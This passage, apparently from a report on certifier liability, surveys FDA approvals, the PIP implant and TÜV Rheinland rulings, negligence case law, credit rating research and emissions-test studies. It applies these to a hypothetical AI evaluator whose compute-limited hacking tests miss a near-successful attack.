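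Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys followed a similar path in a different FDA centre. It uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin, and costs $3.2 million. Peter Marks, who ran the centre, overruled sceptical reviewers to grant accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October. Marks found secondary results, such as how quickly boys could get up from the floor, persuasive enough, and overruled his staff again. In June 2024 the FDA gave full approval for walking patients aged four and over, and accelerated approval for those who could no longer walk, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys*.

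In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients. In July, after an adult died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed within days. A week later the FDA let it resume supplying patients who could walk.

In November the FDA removed its approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk, added its strongest warning to the label, and ordered a study of liver injury in about 200 patients. The changes addressed concerns doctors had raised from the start, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s label changes to Sarepta’s Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025). The drug stayed on the market for patients aged four and over who can walk. By July 2026 its sales were falling, Sarepta had lost most of its market value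 in two years, and a new chief executive was taking over, according to Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026).

Marks, who had approved Elevidys twice, lost his job at the FDA in spring 2025, before the second death, over a dispute with the health secretary about vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, restricted the drug and immediately faced attacks from conservative activists and complaints from patients' families. He resigned in July, days after the agency halted shipments, and returned within two weeks.

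### The case against caution

Many economists think that regulators like the FDA are too cautious. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Reviewers who approve a good drug six months early get no such recognition. Alexander Schmidt, who led the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the FDA had approved and none on its failure to approve one. The earlier arithmetic implies that officials who are blamed for bad approvals but not for delays will demand more certainty than patients would want.

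Patients should want more certainty about drugs for some diseases than for others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting useful ones. The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, they calculated that the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than the usual standard. The exact numbers depend on how heavily one weighs side effects against the disease, but a single threshold for all diseases is hard to defend.

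Recent cases fit the theory of the timid regulator badly. Senior officials approved Aduhelm, eteplirsen and Elevidys over the objections of some or all of their reviewers. In each case, patients and their families had organised, which made the victims of delay visible. Three of the six advisers who voted for eteplirsen were patient or consumer representatives. AIDS activists, who protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, did much to bring about accelerated approval. Regulators are probably more cautious when the people who would benefit from a drug don't know who they are, as with one that prevents heart attacks.

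A lower threshold for approval is easier to justify for Duchenne or Alzheimer's drugs than for an arthritis painkiller like Vioxx, which had plenty of substitutes. But a regulator that lowers the threshold has to correct its mistakes quickly. The FDA gave approvals readily but was slow to correct its mistakes. Researchers have also studied whether review deadlines and officials' later jobs in industry affect the FDA's decisions.

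### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

Europe's system for devices used to appeal to critics of the FDA because it was often faster. For all but the simplest devices, the manufacturer hires a notified body, which is usually a private firm. A national government authorises each notified body to check devices against European law. If the device passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the European Union. Manufacturers can choose a notified body in any member state, so notified bodies compete for clients much as rating agencies do.

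Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under this system. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system and examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. From about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Before each visit, PIP staff hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork that would have revealed its use. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or inspected the company's business records.

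TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that the law required it to check the quality system, not the implants themselves. This is the procedural-compliance defence again, and French and German courts later disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. But an inspector could easily have found the fraud by comparing PIP's invoices with its sales, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

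French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and took the implants off the market. By then about 300,000 women around the world had them. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. PIP went bankrupt, so the women had little chance of compensation from it and turned to TÜV Rheinland, which was still in business.

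The FDA had inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell a saline-filled implant in America, and sent it a warning letter about poor manufacturing. PIP's silicone implants never reached the American market, partly because the FDA had severely restricted all silicone implants in 1992 over fears that they caused disease throughout the body. It kept the restrictions until 2006, although large studies in the 1990s had found little support for those fears. The restrictions were probably too cautious, but they happened to protect American women from PIP's fraud.

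In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to visit factories unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the raw materials each factory bought with the products it made. Governments also began to inspect notified bodies jointly, so that a lenient country could no longer supervise its own notified bodies alone. A stricter regulation that took effect in 2021 made surprise inspections legally mandatory at least once every five years, in addition to yearly announced ones. Manufacturers must also disclose whether another notified body has refused the same device, which makes it harder for them to look for a more lenient one.

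The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. Many notified bodies left the market or failed to requalify under the new rules, and those that remained could not keep up with the work. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device, to replace their old certificates. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, after doctors and manufacturers complained that cost and delay were driving useful devices off the market.

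## Court decisions: who can sue a certifier, and whether following the rules is a defence

TÜV Rheinland had never promised anything to the women who sued it over their PIP implants. For a century, courts have heard similar claims against certifiers from lenders, cargo owners, patients and investors. In a negligence case, the claimant normally has to prove that the certifier owed them a duty of care, that its work fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the loss. Many claims fail because the court finds no duty, so it doesn't need to decide whether the work was good enough. None of the cases below involved an AI evaluator, so they apply to one only by analogy.

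### Lenders and investors who relied on a report

In February 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, had a net worth of $1.07 million. The company was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger below the real total, and a junior accountant had added them in without checking. Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on seeing certified accounts before it lent Stern money. Stern went bankrupt within a year. A jury found the auditors negligent and awarded Ultramares $187,576.

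New York's highest court agreed that the audit could be called careless but threw out the award. Cardozo (1931) wrote in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* that if auditors owed care to everybody who might read a balance sheet, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The auditors had given Stern 32 numbered copies and knew that it would show them to lenders, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares. Nine years earlier, the same court had made public weighers compensate a buyer of beans for certifying a false weight. The weighers had given the buyer a copy of their certificate for use in the sale, so they knew who would lose money if they were wrong, and roughly how much.

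Cardozo held that auditors can still be liable for fraud to strangers, including lenders. An auditor commits fraud if it states something as a known fact without knowing whether it is true, or gives an opinion it does not genuinely hold. Gross negligence is evidence of such fraud. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim because a jury could find that the auditors had "closed their eyes to the obvious".

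Many American states have since allowed slightly more people to sue. They follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which judges often adopt. It makes professionals who carelessly supply false information liable to the limited group they meant to guide, or knew their client meant to guide, in the kind of transaction they had in mind. If a company tells its auditor that it wants a report to support a bank loan, the bank that makes the loan can sue. An investor who finds the same report in a public filing usually can't.

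California's Supreme Court took this approach to auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors lost their money in Osborne Computer. Massachusetts followed. An opinion excerpted in *B. Economic Harm* justifies the approach by noting that the auditor works from information the client supplies, and that the client then controls who sees the report. This reasoning also fits AI evaluators.

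Section 552 also makes anyone under a public duty to supply information liable to everyone the duty was meant to protect. This clause could matter more for AI than it has for accounting. If a law required evaluators to publish their findings for the benefit of a model's users, those users could argue that they were no longer an indeterminate class.

English law is at least as strict with investors. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even though it already owned shares when it bought more. The law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise managers, but Caparo had used this one to decide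 what to buy. Since *Caparo*, English judges deciding a new kind of claim have asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

### People who suffer physical harm

Courts are more willing to let people sue a certifier when they have suffered injuries. Cardozo distinguished a dangerous object, whose maker could already be liable to strangers, from "the explosive power resident in words". A certificate for a physical product involves both, because it is a statement about an object that may be dangerous.

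Section 324A of the same Restatement covers anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, for one party and should recognise that it is necessary to protect another. They are liable for injuries caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on them.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, for negligent misrepresentation. She said she had slipped on her kitchen floor because her new shoes, which carried the magazine's seal, had dangerously slippery soles. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. The court held that Hearst owed buyers a duty of care because it had presented itself as an independent expert and profited from the advertising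 that the seal attracted. The court refused to impose strict liability and did not decide whether the testing had been careless. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court had let a similar claim proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded.

Courts have disagreed about whether bodies that set standards in a young science are liable to people harmed. The American Association of Blood Banks wrote standards for blood banks and inspected them. In the early 1980s, before a direct test for AIDS existed, it resisted proposals to screen donors' blood with an indirect test for AIDS risk. In *Snyder* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association, won by a man infected by a transfusion in 1984. A California appeals court rejected a similar claim in *N.N.V.* (1999), partly because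 experts had still disagreed about the danger and the remedy. The California decision would favour an AI evaluator, since experts still disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model.

American courts have also distinguished inspectors who replace a company's own safety work from those who add to it. In *Blessing v. United States* (1978), a federal court held that an inspector takes over an employer's duty only if the inspector's work supplants the employer's efforts. The British institute's description of itself as a "secondary check" would help it under that part of section 324A, but less so if the developer had cut its own testing because outsiders were doing some.

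The British precedent hardest for victims to overcome concerns the *Nicholas H*, a ship whose hull cracked in 1986 while it was carrying metal ores across the Atlantic. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary welding after the owner objected. The welds failed a day after the ship sailed, and it sank a week later with about $6 million of cargo. International rules capped the shipowner's liability at about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest.

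The cargo owners lost by four votes to one in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), although the judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and the loss foreseeable. The majority reasoned that a duty of care would upset the agreed division of risk between shipowners and cargo owners, add another layer of insurance, and might lead classification societies to refuse the riskiest ships. The cargo owners could insure themselves and nobody had died, whereas in *Perrett v Collins* (1998) a passenger was injured when a home-built aircraft crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified the aircraft as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care.

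### The TÜV Rheinland rulings

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. German judges referred her case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it has signs that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017) stressed that responsibility still lies first with the manufacturer. The court left the conditions for damages to national law, so according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the ruling did more to clarify a notified body's role than to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

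National courts then read the same European rule differently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the established facts contained no such warning signs. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also sided with the firm. It describes the German courts as unanimous, which is true of the final results, but in February 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body, and sent one case back to a lower court. German claimants lost more because courts found no breach of duty than because courts found that no duty existed.

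French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed that reversal in 2018 because TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) then heard the case and upheld liability. In a separate group of cases, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and refused 6,205 whose papers did not show that they had the certified model. A third appeal court, in Versailles, ruled for TÜV.

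The decisive facts came from PIP's purchasing records. In 2004 the company bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the computer but had not falsified its purchases of the approved gel. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, as would asking the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

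TÜV Rheinland argued that professional standards required only periodic audits and sampling, and that matching purchases of one gel to production of one implant was complicated. The judges rejected these arguments and also upheld the finding that its French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor, was in breach. As CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* points out, a manufacturer's fraud is therefore not necessarily a defence for the certifier in France if a proper inspection would have found it.

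The French reasoning gives auditors a reason to examine fewer records. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the court held them responsible for what its records contained. An auditor who never opened those records might have argued that it had no warning. The judges partly addressed this by noting the auditors' own evidence that checking supplies was one of the first steps in an audit, so skipping it would also have looked careless. AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer gives them thousands of pages of test logs, because a court could hold them responsible for every anomaly in logs they said they had reviewed.

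The 2023 ruling left the amount of compensation open. The appeal court in Aix had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction. Women who received implants before the November 2004 audit may therefore have a weaker claim. The court also overturned a Versailles judgment that had favoured the firm, *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reported. All the cases went to Lyon for another hearing, and the parties could appeal those decisions too, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the Cour de cassation confirmed in two further rulings, in January and June 2024, that the certifier could be liable.

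Some claimants had received money by then. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that rate, paying all 13,456 women whose claims the court had accepted would cost about €223 million, more than most AI evaluators could pay.

### Credit ratings as opinions

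In American courts, credit rating agencies long defended themselves by comparing a rating to a newspaper editorial. The First Amendment protects opinions on matters of public concern, and a publisher is rarely liable for being wrong. The agencies rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy. A Connecticut public authority that had lent Enron money sued them, but in 2005 a federal judge in Texas accepted the defence and dismissed the claim.

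It worked less well for ratings that few people saw. *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009) concerned an investment fund called Cheyne, which held mortgage securities and sold its own notes with top ratings from Moody's and S&P. Cheyne collapsed in 2007. Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to dismiss the fraud claim, because the agencies had given these ratings to a select group of investors and not to the general public. The agencies also called the ratings opinions, but that did not end the case, because investors alleged that the agencies did not believe them. The parties settled in 2013, so no jury decided whether that was true. California's public pension fund, CalPERS, bought notes from Cheyne and two similar funds, and a state appeals court let it sue for negligent misrepresentation. S&P and Moody's settled with CalPERS for a combined $255 million.

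After a full trial, an Australian court found the rating agency S&P negligent. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created a complex bet on companies' creditworthiness. S&P rated it AAA, and a group of local councils in New South Wales bought notes tied to it. Within about two years they had lost more than 90 per cent of their investment. The trial judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. S&P had taken a crucial assumption about market volatility from the bank without checking it against the data.

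The appeal court agreed in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), and held that Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability did not apply. S&P did not know the councils' names, but it knew that its rating was for people considering these particular notes, and their total losses could not exceed what the notes cost. Disclaimers telling investors not to rely on the rating did not protect S&P, because the rating was meant for investors to rely on.

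A published AI evaluation is more like a newspaper's product review than Cheyne's ratings were, and American courts might well protect it as speech. They would probably give less protection to a confidential report that a developer commissions and shows to a few large customers. Evaluators that publish more openly may therefore be safer from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

### When a government certifier is immune

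Americans can sue their federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over acts that involve policy discretion. In 1973 a fire that started in a lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline and victims' families argued that the American aviation authority should never have certified the 707, because the lavatory's waste bin did not meet the authority's own fire rules.

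A unanimous Supreme Court rejected the claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). The authority lacked the staff to inspect everything, so it had chosen to make manufacturers responsible for compliance and to spot-check their work. The Court treated this as a policy decision about how to use limited money. It held that inspectors who applied the policy were also using discretion, even if none of them had looked at the bin.

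*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a two-month-old baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family said that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that its own rules required, and had later released a batch that failed its standards. The Supreme Court, again unanimous, let the case continue without deciding whether these claims were true. It held that officials have no discretion when a law or regulation prescribes what they must do. When they do have a choice, immunity covers it only if it is the kind that involves public policy.

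So a public evaluator with detailed compulsory procedures is easier to sue than one free to test as it sees fit. A legislature that wanted to make government testers answerable in court could require specific steps by law, but testers might then do only those steps.

Claims for financial loss face another barrier in America. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple sued the government after buying a house that a federal agency had carelessly overvalued. They lost because the government has kept its immunity from claims based on misrepresentation. A company that relied on an inaccurate federal report about an AI model would probably lose for the same reason.

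Immunity is narrower in some other countries. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that an administrative court in Montreuil held the French state at fault in the PIP case because its medical regulator did not take the steps needed to investigate between April and December 2009.

### Following the rules as a defence

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed a weather warning that led other tugs to shelter. Although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Radios were cheap, the danger was obvious, and Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

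*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts measure conduct by reasonable practice, not just common practice. This can help or hurt evaluators. Ignoring a well-known standard is evidence of carelessness, but if the entire field runs tests that are too short, following its custom does not guarantee protection in court.

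Judges usually defer more to professionals than to tug owners, since they hesitate to tell a surgeon or an accountant how to work. *Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows this deference and how easily professionals can lose it. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 using a document with false figures. Its auditors, Peat Marwick, argued that they had investigated reasonably, a defence known as due diligence. The judge said that accountants need meet no higher standard than their own profession's, but rejected the defence. The man in charge of the final review was not yet a qualified accountant, had spent about 20 hours on it, and had skipped some steps in the firm's written programme. He asked managers questions and accepted their answers. If he had followed the programme, the firm would have had a good defence.

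A year later an appeals court considered the case of auditors who said they *had* met professional standards. Continental Vending had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, which had passed money on to Continental's president to trade shares. He could not repay it, and the debt was secured mainly by his own shares, largely in Continental itself. The auditors knew much of this, but the note they approved for the accounts disclosed very little of it. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud.

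Eight independent experts testified that the accounts complied with accepted principles. The trial judge told the jury that compliance was strong evidence of good faith but not conclusive, and that they had to decide whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture. The jury convicted all three auditors. The appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Simon* (1969), ruling in effect that no accounting rule allows an auditor to hide looting it knows about. Auditors complained that they could no longer rely on their profession's own rules. President Nixon later pardoned the three.

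The same issue had come up earlier in *Ultramares*. Touche, Niven said that it had examined about 200 invoices by random sampling, a normal method. Cardozo accepted that sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries, but nobody had checked the 17 invoices behind the fictitious sales, which were entered in the ledger in different handwriting.

Following the rules works best as a defence when the certifier made a narrow claim, took every step a competent peer would have taken and saw nothing odd. German courts accepted this defence from TÜV Rheinland on roughly that basis. It fails if the certifier skipped its own steps, ignored a warning sign, or signed a statement that followed every rule but was misleading. It may also fail, though less often, if the accepted procedure is itself unreasonable. Researchers have used mock trials to test whether jurors are more or less lenient than judges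 toward defendants who followed the rules.

### Whether approval protects the approved product

A manufacturer may also try to use an approval as a defence. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on the label. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law, claiming that its design and label were defective. The FDA had put this type of device through its most thorough review, which takes about 1,200 hours of staff time on average. Congress had also barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a jury award would amount to such a requirement, so the claims failed.

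In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to the maker of a pacemaker part. The FDA had cleared the part because it resembled devices already on sale, using a shorter process that took about 20 hours on average and did not establish that the part was safe. A maker's protection therefore depended on what the regulator had examined.

Drug makers get less protection than device makers. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which mentioned the danger but did not forbid the method. A jury awarded Levine about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had not written a clause for drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.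 The majority saw state lawsuits as a useful source of information about drugs already in use, as they had been with Vioxx.

The difference between the two cases came mainly from Congress's wording. Under the device rule, a patient injured by a fully reviewed device may be unable to recover from the manufacturer, because the FDA approved the device, or from the FDA, because government immunity protects discretionary decisions such as approval. If a legislature gave approved AI models similar protection, someone else would need to be answerable for the approval.

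### Applying the cases to an AI evaluator

Suppose the evaluator imagined earlier, a private American firm, ran forty hacking tests for a developer. In one test, the model was close to breaking into the target when it reached its computing limit. A tester noted this in the log, but the contract did not require a longer run. The firm reported that it had "found no evidence" that the model could carry out a serious attack, and the developer published the report and released the model. A criminal then gave the model more computing power and used it to shut down a hospital's network. A patient died because treatment was delayed, the hospital lost $50 million, and the developer's share price collapsed.

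Shareholders have a weak negligence case against the evaluator, because the firm wrote the report for the developer and had no particular investors in mind. This is close to settled in most American states and in England. It is settled that the firm would have to prove due diligence, as Peat Marwick had to, if it had agreed to let the developer include the report in a share-offering document as an expert's opinion.

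A company that bought access to the model after reading the report would be in a position between the two. If the developer had told the evaluator that it would use the report to persuade three named hospitals, section 552 would probably allow those hospitals to sue for money they lost by relying on it. If the hospitals had merely found the report on the developer's website, they would probably lose. The hospital in the example would find it harder to sue if it never bought the model or read the report, because its loss is largely financial and it did not rely on the report.

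The patient's family has the most sympathetic claim, but its outcome is hard to predict. Their lawyers would cite section 324A, *Hanberry* and the exploding extinguisher case. The evaluator would reply that it had only added to the developer's own testing, that a criminal caused the death, and that the developer would have released the model regardless of the report's findings. The last point distinguishes the evaluator from TÜV Rheinland, because PIP could not lawfully have sold its implants without TÜV Rheinland's certificate. The family would want internal messages showing that the developer released the model because of the report.

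If a court did recognise a duty, the log would probably defeat the firm's defence that it had followed the rules. Like the missing gel, the unfinished attack was a sign of trouble in a record that the evaluator itself had made, and a longer run was an obvious next step. Without that note, the firm could argue that it had done what competent evaluators do, and it would have a good chance of winning. It is uncertain how good, because AI evaluators have no long-established professional standard and a judge might have to choose between rival experts.

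The report's claim that the firm "found no evidence" is a statement of fact, and the firm's own log contradicts it. If someone at the firm knew the statement was false, or signed the report without caring whether it was true, readers the firm expected to rely on the report could sue for fraud even if they could not sue for negligence. The firm would have been much safer writing that the model failed all forty tests within a stated computing limit and came close to passing one.

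A federal agency that did the same work would almost certainly be immune for choosing forty tests and a low computing limit, because *Varig* covers that sort of choice. If a regulation had required a longer run after any near miss, the family could rely on *Berkovitz* to overcome that immunity. Britain's AI Security Institute has no equivalent blanket protection, and an English court would first ask whether it owed the patient a duty of care. Because the House of Lords held in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) that a bank was not liable for a credit reference it gave "without responsibility", the institute's disclaimers would help against a company that lost money, but much less against a bereaved family.

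The favourable report would not protect the developer the way Medtronic was protected, because no act of Congress gives a private evaluation that effect. At most it would be evidence that the developer had been careful, and California now has its own rule on that subject. The report could even hurt the developer if the family showed that the developer's engineers had received the log before release.

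## Statistical studies of payment, careers, liability and inspection

Economists study whether fees, job offers, lawsuits or inspections change how certifiers behave by comparing many approvals given under different conditions, whereas court cases and accident inquiries start with an approval that went wrong. Economists seldom know the right verdict, so they use proxies. Some proxies measure strictness, such as how often a certifier passes a product or how high its ratings are. Others measure accuracy, such as how well ratings predict which companies will default on their debts. Several disputes in this research arise because a certifier can become stricter without becoming more accurate.

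### Who pays the certifier

Investors used to pay for credit ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's did not change how it charged in 1974, so its ratings serve as a comparison. Anything that affected bonds in general, such as a stronger economy, should have moved both agencies' ratings.

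The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category. It cut the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern, so the fees are the most likely explanation.

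But S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that started charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies that investors still paid, possibly because a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. The two findings are compatible, since payment by issuers could have made S&P both better informed and more generous. Neither finding is a good guide to the far more complex mortgage securities of 2006.

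Economists also disagree about how the fees that drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 sped up its reviews. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, summarise the main studies. Olson estimated that the fees cut the average review time by 34 per cent, more than the extra resources alone could explain. Carpenter and others attributed the faster reviews to staff numbers, not the source of the money, and estimated that every 100 additional employees cut approval times by 3.3 months. These results concern speed and don't show whether the FDA's decisions became better or worse.

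### Competition between certifiers

Bolton and colleagues predicted that a second rating agency could make ratings worse. Economists could test this using the growth of Fitch, the smallest of the three large agencies. In 1997 Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the typical industry, and by 2007 it issued about a third. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17 per cent in the late 1990s to 42 per cent in the early 2000s, while in air, sea and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

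Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that S&P and Moody's became more generous where Fitch gained more market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one notch higher, for example A instead of A−. After they adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence for it weakened. For individual bonds, the effect was about one bond in 17.

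The effect on accuracy looked larger. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Ratings that separate risky companies from safe ones less well are less useful, whatever their average level. But only about 1 per cent of the observations ended in default, so these ratios depend on a small number of defaults.

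The main weakness is that Fitch did not choose industries at random, and it might have grown fastest where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found some evidence against this, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch was strong. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the American corporate bond market, tried to remove the influence of unobservable industry characteristics, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

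Evidence from other countries gives Becker and Milbourn some support. Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and their colleagues studied 25 years of corporate ratings around the world and found that S&P and Moody's gave more generous ratings when they lost market power, according to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where Hung and Wang teach. They looked closely at Japan, where American regulators officially recognised a local rival, Japan Credit Rating Agency, in 2007. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies then rose relative to its ratings elsewhere. The timing fits only loosely, because S&P's share of the Japanese market had peaked in 2004, and the local agency's share fell after 2007, from about 70 to 60 per cent.

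The stricter ratings that came with market power were timelier but also contained more false warnings about companies that did not default. The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

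The most convincing study of competition is *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licenses private garages to run these tests, and a garage that fails a customer's car may lose that customer's repair work to a more lenient garage nearby. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times this average effect.

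Areas with many garages might simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues made two further comparisons. They first looked at 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

They then used a rule that differed by model year. A mechanic can hide a car's faults by clearing the fault codes in its computer, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks to incomplete. Inspectors could continue a test with two incomplete checks if the car was from 2000 or earlier, but with only one if it was newer, so cheating was harder on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for both patterns.

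New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, and they could not attract customers with lower prices because the state fixed the price of a test. This gives reason to doubt that new firms will raise standards in AI evaluation, although a new evaluator could compete on price or expertise.

Nobody retested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from the pass rates. Another study of emissions tests makes that inference more plausible. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Few owners could have repaired their cars that quickly.

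### Where analysts and reviewers go next

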